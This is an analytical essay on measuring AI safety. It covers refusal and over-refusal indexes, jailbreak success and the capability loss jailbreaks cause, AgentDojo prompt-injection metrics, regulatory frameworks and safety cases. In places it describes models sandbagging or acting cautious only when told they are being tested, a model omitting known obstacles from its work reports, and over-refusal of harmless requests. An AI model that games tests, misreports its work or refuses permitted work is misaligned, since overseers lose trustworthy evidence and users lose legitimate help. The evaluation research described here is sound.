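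HELM Safety also includes a set called Anthropic Red Team, which comes from transcripts of people attacking a live model. HELM reuses the transcripts as a fixed list of attack questions, according to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks into a standard suite and reports an overall mean. Four of the five include harmful requests that a model should refuse, and the other, BBQ, tests for social bias. The paper had good reason to propose a standard suite, citing a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

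By June 2026 the suite had results for 81 models, whose scores hardly differed on three of the four refusal tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) reports average pass rates of 92% to 94% on those three and 67% on HarmBench. If two models tie on everything else and differ by 20 points on HarmBench, a plain average of the five tests puts them four points apart. A reader who sees only averages of 90% and 94% cannot tell that the whole gap comes from one set of direct requests.

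### An index with five parts

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index to help people choose a model. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists the index's five parts. Four are versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

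The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. That makes it easier to agree on what a model should refuse. For each type of harm there are harmful requests and harmless ones, and the firm combines the refusal rate on the harmful requests with the compliance rate on the harmless ones in a "refusal-weighted mean". In an ordinary weighted mean the formula would be:

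score = w × R + (1 − w) × C

Here R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, C is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is more than one half. Suppose, purely for illustration, that w is 2/3. Two quite different models then get the same score:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95% | 70% | 86.7 |
| Permissive model | 85% | 90% | 86.7 |

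With these weights, one point of refusal is worth two points of compliance. Whether that suits a product depends on its traffic. Suppose a company gets 1,000 harmful requests a month and 50,000 harmless ones on the same subjects. The strict model would answer 50 of the harmful requests and refuse 15,000 of the harmless ones, while the permissive model would answer 150 and refuse 5,000. The strict model would therefore prevent 100 harmful replies but add 10,000 unnecessary refusals, so the company should regard the two models as equal only if it thinks a harmful reply is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. For a company with as many harmful requests as harmless ones, that ratio would be 2 instead of 100.

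In general, the right weight w for the abuse score satisfies w / (1 − w) = k × h / b, where k is how many times worse a harmful reply is than a failure on a harmless request, h is the number of harmful requests, and b is the number of harmless ones. The publisher of an index can't know these values for every buyer.

The score also depends on the type of mean. With a weighted arithmetic mean and w at 2/3, a model that refuses everything still scores 66.7. A weighted geometric mean, R^w × C^(1−w), would give that model zero because it multiplies the two rates, but models with different rates could still get the same score.

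### When the weights decide the ranking

Published results show how much can depend on the weights. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart and reports two scores out of 100, one for potential risk and one for over-refusal, with lower being better for both. The last three columns of the table below combine these scores using the formula above, with 100 minus the risk score standing in for the refusal rate. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to new ones.

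| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Combined, w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 | w = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 41.4 |

OpenAI's o1 leads at equal weights, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads when refusal counts for three-quarters of the score. They switch places when the refusal weight is about 0.69. At a weight of 2/3 they are half a point apart, and someone who saw only that column would think them nearly identical, although Claude's over-refusal score was about four times as high. The two weaker models stay in third and fourth place throughout, so a composite has some use. It is least informative about models that are close together, which are the ones a buyer is likely to be choosing between.

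An average can also combine results for attackers of different strength. An index might average five equally weighted refusal tests, four with plain requests and one with attacks. A model that refuses 99.7% of the plain requests and 0.6% of the attacks, roughly Kimi K3.1 Pro at its worst, would score 79.9%. A model that refuses 80% in all five tests would score 80%. But a determined attacker will use whatever works, so the first model would offer them almost no resistance.

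Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) itself, without safety classifiers. This is a fair comparison for the abuse question because it simulates a motivated abuser, who could also leave the classifiers off. It is less fair for a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own filters, since the open model was tested without filters and the others may have had them.

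### Willingness and ability

A harmful reply that is any use to an abuser requires a model that complies and also knows how to do the task. The chance of getting one is:

P(harmful help) = P(the model complies) × P(the reply works, if it complies)

If a score multiplies how often a model tries to help by how often its attempts succeed, a capable model that usually refuses can get the same score as one that usually tries and fails. For example, a model that attempts 10% of requests and succeeds in 90% of those attempts scores 0.09, as does a model that attempts 90% and succeeds in 10%.

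| | Complies | Reply works | Harmful help | Harmful help if an attacker makes it always comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but reluctant | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Willing but inept | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The able model's safety depends entirely on its safeguards, and one good jailbreak makes it ten times as dangerous. The inept model has hardly any safeguards to defeat. It becomes dangerous when its developer trains a more capable version and nobody notices that the old safety score reflected incompetence. A dangerous-capability test would distinguish the two models, because testers bring the first factor as close to 1 as they can and then measure the second.

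In HarmBench, a model can appear well behaved because it lacks an ability. Of the 398 requests that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 ask for copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a song depends mostly on whether it memorised the song in training, so a model that remembers few lyrics can pass without objecting to the request. A statistical model with separate scales for plain requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and copyright requests predicted held-out answers better than any single scale did, which suggests that the answers don't all reflect one tendency to refuse. Results for plain requests had a correlation of 0.79 with results for scenario requests, but only 0.45 with results for copyright requests.

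Removing the copyright items narrowed the gap but did not close it, so memory can't fully explain it. The finding also depends on HELM's two AI judges and on counting a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

### The cost of a jailbreak to the answer

The two factors aren't independent, because a jailbreak that makes a model comply can also make it worse at the task. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) noticed this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* while investigating why papers so often reported success rates near 100%. People who read the replies judged the jailbreaks much less effective than the usual scoring methods suggested, partly because jailbreaks that bypassed a model's safety training tended to reduce its abilities.

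The StrongREJECT benchmark uses prompts that call for specific harmful information, and its grader takes into account how useful the reply is. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce a version of the grader's instructions, under which the grader records whether the model refused, then gives marks from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific the reply was, choosing the higher mark when in doubt. Publishing only the combined result merges willingness and quality, even though the grader recorded them separately.

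It is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects, such as mathematics and biology, where the right answers are known. They could then jailbreak a model into doing mathematics and check its answers. Across eight jailbreaks and five sets of questions, they found a consistent loss of accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax. In mathematics, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

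A tax of that size can leave the attacker worse off. The able but reluctant model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and 90% of those replies work, so the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. If a jailbreak makes the model comply every time but cuts the share of working replies by 92%, to about 7%, the attacker succeeds about 7% of the time. A test that counted refusals would show compliance rising from 10% to 100%, the worst possible result.

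Still, 92% was the worst case, and an attacker can try different jailbreaks to find one with a low tax. A model that has learned to refuse algebra may also respond to a jailbreak differently from one with a developer's full safety training, so the size of the tax on real weapons questions is uncertain.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found the same mixture in tests unrelated to jailbreaks. In *Safetywashing*, they examined whether models did better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 general benchmarks, including mathematics and medical questions. From these scores they extracted the single scale on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They called a model's position on this scale its capabilities score. They then calculated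 the rank correlation between that score and the scores on each safety benchmark, adjusted so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, with enough context to answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
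| BBQ, with ambiguous context | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top four rows behave much like additional tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. A developer could do this without intending to mislead anyone, by training a bigger model and reporting that its TruthfulQA score went up.

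The tests with high correlations mostly measure what a model knows, while those with the lowest correlations mostly measure what it tends to do. For example, a model can recognise flattery as a fault and still flatter. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations. The two halves of the BBQ benchmark show why, since their correlations go in opposite directions.

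A high correlation between ability and a safety score doesn't prove that ability causes the score, because the developers with the most money for training may also spend the most on safety. The test can still be useful. An insurer wants a model that knows the facts, and shouldn't care whether the benchmark's designers called that safety. But it is a mistake to use such a score as evidence about abuse, because more ability often makes abuse worse.

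### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

A much larger analysis from August 2026 shows how little of the variation one scale can capture. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, two of them at AISI, collected answers from 192 models to the 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory is a method from human exams. It estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they pass, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder or more revealing than others:

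P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance changes as θ moves away from b.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then asked how many underlying scales they needed to explain the pattern. For the second step, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every question they had kept. One scale explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

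| Scale | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, so the first scale reflects the trade-off that Cui and colleagues had already found among 32 models. OR-Bench-Hard's correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so an average of the two has little meaning.

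Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object that an unweighted average gives extra weight to whatever several similar tests measure, and that a model can raise it by refusing more of everything. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and one, OR-Bench-Hard, penalises over-refusal. If a developer makes a model stricter and it gains 4 points on each of the five but loses 15 on OR-Bench-Hard, the average of all eight rises by 0.6 points. The developer can then truthfully report a higher safety score, even though the model refuses more harmless requests.

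The evidence that one scale is inadequate is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of scales. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by matching strings of text, so the contextual-harm scale may partly reflect the scoring method. Because none of the eight measures general skill, the analysis doesn't show how much skill contributes to each scale. The 2024 result for TruthfulQA suggests that skill could contribute a lot to truthfulness, though Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of that test.

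Separate scores needn't cost much. About ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, estimated the full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than the same number chosen at random. Using so few questions cuts the cost of running those benchmarks by at least 97%.

Individual answers can also reveal when a model is behaving unusually well for the test. In one experiment, researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, but only in the category of harm where they were weakest. The models' overall ability estimates barely changed, but they passed difficult questions while failing easy ones. A statistical check of the answers flagged 90% of these runs, along with 10% of normal ones. When the caution applied to every question, the check caught only 35% of runs, and comparing the model with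 its own earlier results worked much better. These models were following instructions, and a model trained to evade the check might well succeed.

### The case for measuring both together

Developers can exploit split scores to make a model look better than it is. A model that refuses everything would top any ranking based on refusal alone, which is why Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests. A developer does a milder version of the same thing by tightening a filter and reporting only the attacks it stopped. Scale Labs, which publishes FORTRESS results, complains that tests for over-refusal are often separate from tests for jailbreaks. A developer can then quote last spring's over-refusal rate next to this autumn's jailbreak rate, though no version of the model had both.

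Another argument for a single score is practical. Buyers have to weigh the results somehow to pick a model, and they may do it from a vague impression of two charts. If an index publishes its weights, people can at least dispute them.

The first argument is strong, but it only requires testers to measure both things on the same model in the same conditions, and they can still report two results. Scale AI ranks models on its FORTRESS leaderboard by risk score and puts the over-refusal score in brackets. A model that refused everything would appear at the top, but the over-refusal score of 100 beside it would show that it was useless.

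### Three numbers from AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, shows how this works for agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its design. The agent works in one of four simulated settings (office software, banking, travel booking or the Slack messaging service). Each of the more than 900 test cases combines a user's task with an attacker's hidden one, such as sending calendar entries to a stranger. A program then checks what the agent changed, such as whether it moved money, so no AI judge has to interpret the agent's words.

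*AgentDojo* (2024) defines three measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | The share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks |
| Utility under attack | The share of attacked runs in which it solves the user's task with no side effects from the attack |
| Targeted attack success rate | The share of attacked runs in which it does what the attacker wanted |

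An agent that refuses everything scores zero on all three measures, which is clearly a poor result. The second measure matters because an attack can fail to steal anything and still keep the agent from completing its task correctly.

Reading the scores together also helps distinguish safety from incompetence. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of only 4.2% on the easiest AgentDojo tasks, but its utility under attack was just 24.8%. In at least 71% of the attacked runs, the model did neither the user's job nor the attacker's, and its safeguards probably don't deserve credit for that. After further training, one version had a lower attack success rate (0.9%) and a higher utility (31.8%), so improving one score doesn't always worsen the other.

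AgentDojo's testers can also give an agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, which measures whether the agent can do the task separately from whether it falls for the attack. Suppose two agents each have an attack success rate of 4%, but one can do 20% of the attackers' tasks when asked openly and the other can do 80%. The less skilled agent then carries out roughly a fifth of the attacks it is capable of, compared with roughly a twentieth for the more skilled one.

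A single score can also hide how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo tasks, a defence called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attacker still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more often than the fixed attacks had with no defence. Reporting only the success rate of fixed attacks would have made the defence look perfect.

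Even an attack success rate on its own is an average over honest users' requests. *AutoDojo* also found that agents were easier to hijack when the user left more decisions to them. In the banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time for the most open-ended requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. A bank whose customers make open-ended requests such as "deal with this bill" should therefore expect a higher attack success rate than the average.

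AgentDojo therefore answers the complaint about models that refuse everything while keeping the two questions separate. It plots utility against attack success and marks the models that no other model beats on both. A buyer can discard the rest without assigning any weights, but still has to choose among the marked models. This method may not rule out many models. All four in the FORTRESS table would remain, because the lower a model's risk score, the higher its over-refusal score.

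To choose among the options that remain, a buyer needs to estimate how harmful each kind of failure would be and how often attacks occur. Suppose the travel insurer gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1,000 tasks, ten of which contain a hidden instruction, and the AgentDojo rates carry over. Without PIGuard, the model finishes about 895 tasks, and the insurer should expect less than one hijacking, since fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. With PIGuard, it finishes about 544. The insurer would give up about 350 finished tasks to prevent less than one hijacking, which makes sense only if a hijacked agent could do something far worse than leave a claim unprocessed.

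## Weighing the evidence for a release decision

The travel insurer can choose a model by testing candidates on its own claims. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to think about people who will never use it, and legislators have written most of the rules with those people in mind.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this category. Developers must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, run and document adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must also document which tasks the model is for, but they don't have to show that it does them well, and no rule limits over-refusal. This difference can be defended on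 the grounds that a customer who gets bad letters can change supplier, while someone who catches a disease that a stranger made with a model's help had no say in the matter.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Developers who sign must define their own tiers of risk in advance, based on measurable capabilities. They must elicit at least as much from the model as a likely abuser could, and test separately whether the safeguards work when people try to get round them. The chapter also treats a model's own tendencies, such as deceiving users, as a source of risk, but developers may leave these out of their tiers. The code therefore calls for separate evidence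 about capability, safeguards and harm with no attacker, but requires tiers only for capability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for the EU's systemic risks and for the "catastrophic" risks in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also covers the risk that some models used only by OpenAI's staff could evade human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a risk counts as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. A forged hospital bill falls far below that threshold, so the insurer can't assume anyone has tested for it.

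NIST's guidance is voluntary too. In its draft on misuse risk, NIST asks developers to estimate what a model could do for an abuser and, separately, to have red teams check whether an abuser could get past the safeguards. The draft does not cover harm that happens without an attacker. In a second draft, from January 2026, which covers automated benchmarks of any kind, NIST asks evaluators to decide what to measure before they pick a benchmark, and to report their settings and the statistical uncertainty. NIST leaves developers to set the passing scores.

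*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends much the same for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers should run dangerous-capability tests and red teaming before release, set thresholds in advance, and keep a way to shut the model down. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it surveyed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and in most places developers still largely make the release decision themselves.

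### What two developers publish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders.

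A model can reach a capability threshold and still be released. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for hacking, and it released the model two days later. The capability result determined how strong the safeguards had to be, and the release decision then depended on evidence about those safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that evidence in layers, and its jailbreak chapter covers the main model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product. One test uses a fixed set of prompts. Half of them come from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of training, so that a good score would not just reflect practice against familiar attacks. In another test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. Few published tests measure success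 this way, from the attacker's point of view.

To test for harm that occurs without an attacker, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, but its rate may still be too high. OpenAI has a separate requirement for this kind of harm, which is that a model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it. Six days after publishing the card, the company added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

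Tests of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, found different problems under abuse and in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's ratings for the model: Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical weapons, and High for self-improvement, meaning help with AI research. OpenAI also found that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and made it refuse more high-risk requests. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, which is a problem for honest users that doesn't involve attackers.

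Anthropic divides its evidence in a similar way. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the chapters of Anthropic's November card include one on the dangerous capabilities in the company's scaling policy and others on hacking, safeguards and agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, through a long argument with verdicts such as "unlikely".

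| | Dangerous capability | Safeguards | Harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Separate tests; tiers set by each developer | Separate tests; no tier required | Separate evidence; may be part of a tier |
| NIST's misuse draft | Separate estimate; no fixed threshold | Separate red-team tests; no fixed threshold | Outside its scope |
| OpenAI | Separate tests; High and Critical | Separate tests; risks "sufficiently minimized" | Separate tests; a gate before staff use |
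| Anthropic | Separate tests; named thresholds | Separate chapter; part of the overall risk argument | Separate argument; verdicts in words |

The middle column is the weak one because these rules describe adequate safeguards only in general terms, even though a model's safety depends mostly on its safeguards once it has passed a capability threshold. A developer could be as specific as the insurer was about its fraudster and set a standard that it could fail, for instance by promising that no more than one in ten expert teams would get through the safeguards in 100 hours.

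### A fault that the finished product hid

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a weakness in one layer of GPT-6.2 Astra that no test of the complete product would have revealed. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one of its benchmarks measures whether an agent can get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%, so the model had the ability. In a second version, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers but left the refusals the model had learned in training. That version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition.

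SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one with the classifiers off refused 100% of the requests. The model came out on 17 November. The versions with full safeguards refused 100% throughout, so a tester who had tried only those would have seen the same score before and after the fix. The model's own refusals matter if someone jailbreaks the classifiers or steals the account of a trusted customer for whom OpenAI has turned them off.

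The second 100% deserves less weight than the first 2.1%, because it comes from the benchmark that exposed the fault and is only weak evidence about related requests. Majumdar and colleagues also want developers to verify that a fix has not caused new problems, which here would mean checking that the model still helps legitimate biologists. SecureBio has a suitable test. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the older model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, so Sol had room to become stricter.

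### Safety cases

Someone still has to connect results like these to a release decision. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a structured argument called a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie each safety case to a given context, so a case for releasing a model to 50 hospital chemists does not cover releasing it to everyone.

Safety cases were proposed for AI before the leading developers adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI presented them as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers. OpenAI took up the idea publicly in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes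 that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use by staff and public release as separate decisions. Good behaviour in a sealed test environment is only modest evidence in favour of public release.

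To write a safety case, a developer starts with the conclusion it wants to defend and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to bear on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* does this for misalignment in eight numbered claims. The third is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Four smaller claims support it:

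| Evidence | What it suggests about such a misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any one of the four lines of evidence would support alone. That can be legitimate, since four partly independent reasons are better than one, but a single mistake could weaken several of them. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment tests of both the earlier models and these ones are weaker evidence. Readers can see this only because Anthropic has laid out its argument claim by claim.

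In other cases every claim has to hold, so confidence falls with each added claim. If a case needs four independent claims and its writer is 95% sure of each, the whole case is only 81% likely to be sound (0.95^4).

The main argument against safety cases is that their writers usually want the system approved. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. AI developers are at least as likely to assume this about a model they have spent a year building. The best protection is probably to have someone outside the company try to refute the case, much as McDermott and Fox's test team did with the designers' arguments.

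### A worked decision: the chemistry assistant

The following example is invented. A company has built a chemistry assistant and wants to sell it to anyone with a credit card. Real developers face this choice. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, has one part on beneficial abilities such as medicinal chemistry, another on dangerous capabilities, and a third on safeguards, which include access based on trust. The invented company has five results:

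| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 870 of 1,000 real tasks right | It gets about 85% to 89% of tasks like these right | Its mistakes are harmless |
| 12 of 400 harmless questions refused | It refuses about 1.6% to 5.2% of questions like these | Customers will meet a refusal 3% of the time, unless the questions match theirs |
| 14 of 20 hazardous tasks completed, safeguards off | Without safeguards, it can do much of this work | A novice could hurt someone with it |
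| No harmful answer to 520 fixed prompts, safeguards on | It answers fewer than 0.57% of prompts like these harmfully | It will withstand an attacker who adapts |
| One of five expert campaigns succeeded, after 40 hours, safeguards on | An expert can get past the safeguards | Getting past them takes 40 hours |

The third result removes the simplest argument for release, that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous. The 70% success rate applies to 20 selected tasks, not to dangerous chemistry in general. The rate matters less than whether the six failures include the step that stops most would-be poisoners, and whether stronger elicitation would turn some of those failures into successes.

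The fourth and fifth results are compatible, because the fixed prompts represent only a casual abuser. The safety case for a public release has to cover expert abusers too, and one successful attack by an expert refutes the claim that experts can't bypass the safeguards.

How often such experts would succeed is very uncertain. One success in five attempts gives a 95% interval from 0.5% to 72%. If ten of them attack the product independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% at the observed rate, but about 5% at the bottom of the interval. The effort needed is just as uncertain, because the successful campaign took 40 hours but the company has not reported how long the other four lasted. If those also stopped at 40 hours, the testers spent 200 hours in total for one success. If those four lasted 200 hours each, the total was 840 hours. The safeguards would seem about four times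 as easy to defeat in the first case as in the second.

Nobody will know how much a successful attacker gains unless the company runs the 14 tasks through the jailbreak. If the assistant still completes 12 of them, an expert who finds the method gets nearly everything the model can do. If it completes only one, the jailbreak has removed most of the model's usefulness on these tasks. The test takes little work and connects the capability result to the safeguard result.

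None of the five results covers harm that happens without an attacker. The assistant got 130 tasks wrong, and a wrong answer in chemistry can waste time or cause a fire. The company already has the answers and needs only a chemist to check which ones are dangerous.

A cautious decision-maker wants evidence that the product is safe enough before releasing it. A permissive one wants evidence of unacceptable danger before holding it back. They would ask for different things:

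| Result | A cautious decision-maker wants | A permissive decision-maker wants |
|---|---|---|
| 130 wrong answers | A chemist's reading of every one, and a limit on dangerous errors | A count of the dangerous ones, and a warning to users |
| 12 refusals | The same 400 questions again after any change to the safeguards | Fewer refusals, starting with the questions chemists ask most |
| 14 hazardous tasks | More elicitation on the six failures | A comparison with what people can do using a search engine |
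| 520 clean replies | New prompts, in several languages | Nothing more |
| One successful campaign | A repair, then new teams who also get a model with a planted weakness | A repair, and proof that this method no longer works |

The cautious list is expensive, and its last item may be impossible to satisfy by testing alone. To get the upper limit on the experts' success rate below 5%, 59 independent campaigns against the repaired product would all have to fail. At 40 hours each, that is 2,360 hours of expert work. Few companies will pay for this before every release, so a cautious decision-maker has to rely partly on other protection, such as identity checks and a team that watches for attacks.

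The permissive decision-maker's best argument is that if a rival product already gives the same answers to anyone who asks, holding this one back protects hardly anybody and deprives honest chemists of a good tool. It is easy to make that claim about the rival product without checking, so somebody has to try the 14 tasks on it. The argument also becomes circular when every company uses it about the others.

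On these results, the company could reasonably sell the assistant to chemists whose identity and employer it has checked, while it repairs the safeguards needed for a wider release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar application process for biomedical and cybersecurity organisations that want Mythos 5.2. Checking customers reduces the number of attackers and makes them easier to trace, but it does not stop an approved chemist who turns out to be malicious. It also excludes students and people in small firms, who may have good reasons to want the assistant.

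Starting with strict safeguards is also practical because a developer can loosen them later. In June, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. By August, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work in fields like virology and toxicology. The strict start was a real inconvenience to biologists for two months, but a developer that starts loosely and tightens later can't take back what abusers learned in the meantime. With an open-weight model, it can't tighten at all, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

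### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

SecureBio reviews its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. Readers of a report without such a review can ask:

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, with which safeguards, and will customers get the same combination?
2. Who was using the model in each test: a customer, an attacker, or a tester standing in for one?
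3. Who chose the threshold, and did they choose it before they saw the results?
4. What are the counts behind each percentage, and how many of the trials were independent?
5. How did the testers decide that a reply was correct or harmful, and how often was the scorer wrong?
6. If the model failed a dangerous task, how hard did the testers try to make it succeed?
7. If an attack failed, has the same team broken a model with a known weakness?
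8. Do the hours and costs include the attacks that failed?
9. Do the refusal and over-refusal rates come from the same version of the model?
10. Did anyone record what the model did besides the task?
11. Could the developer have changed the method or held back a bad result?
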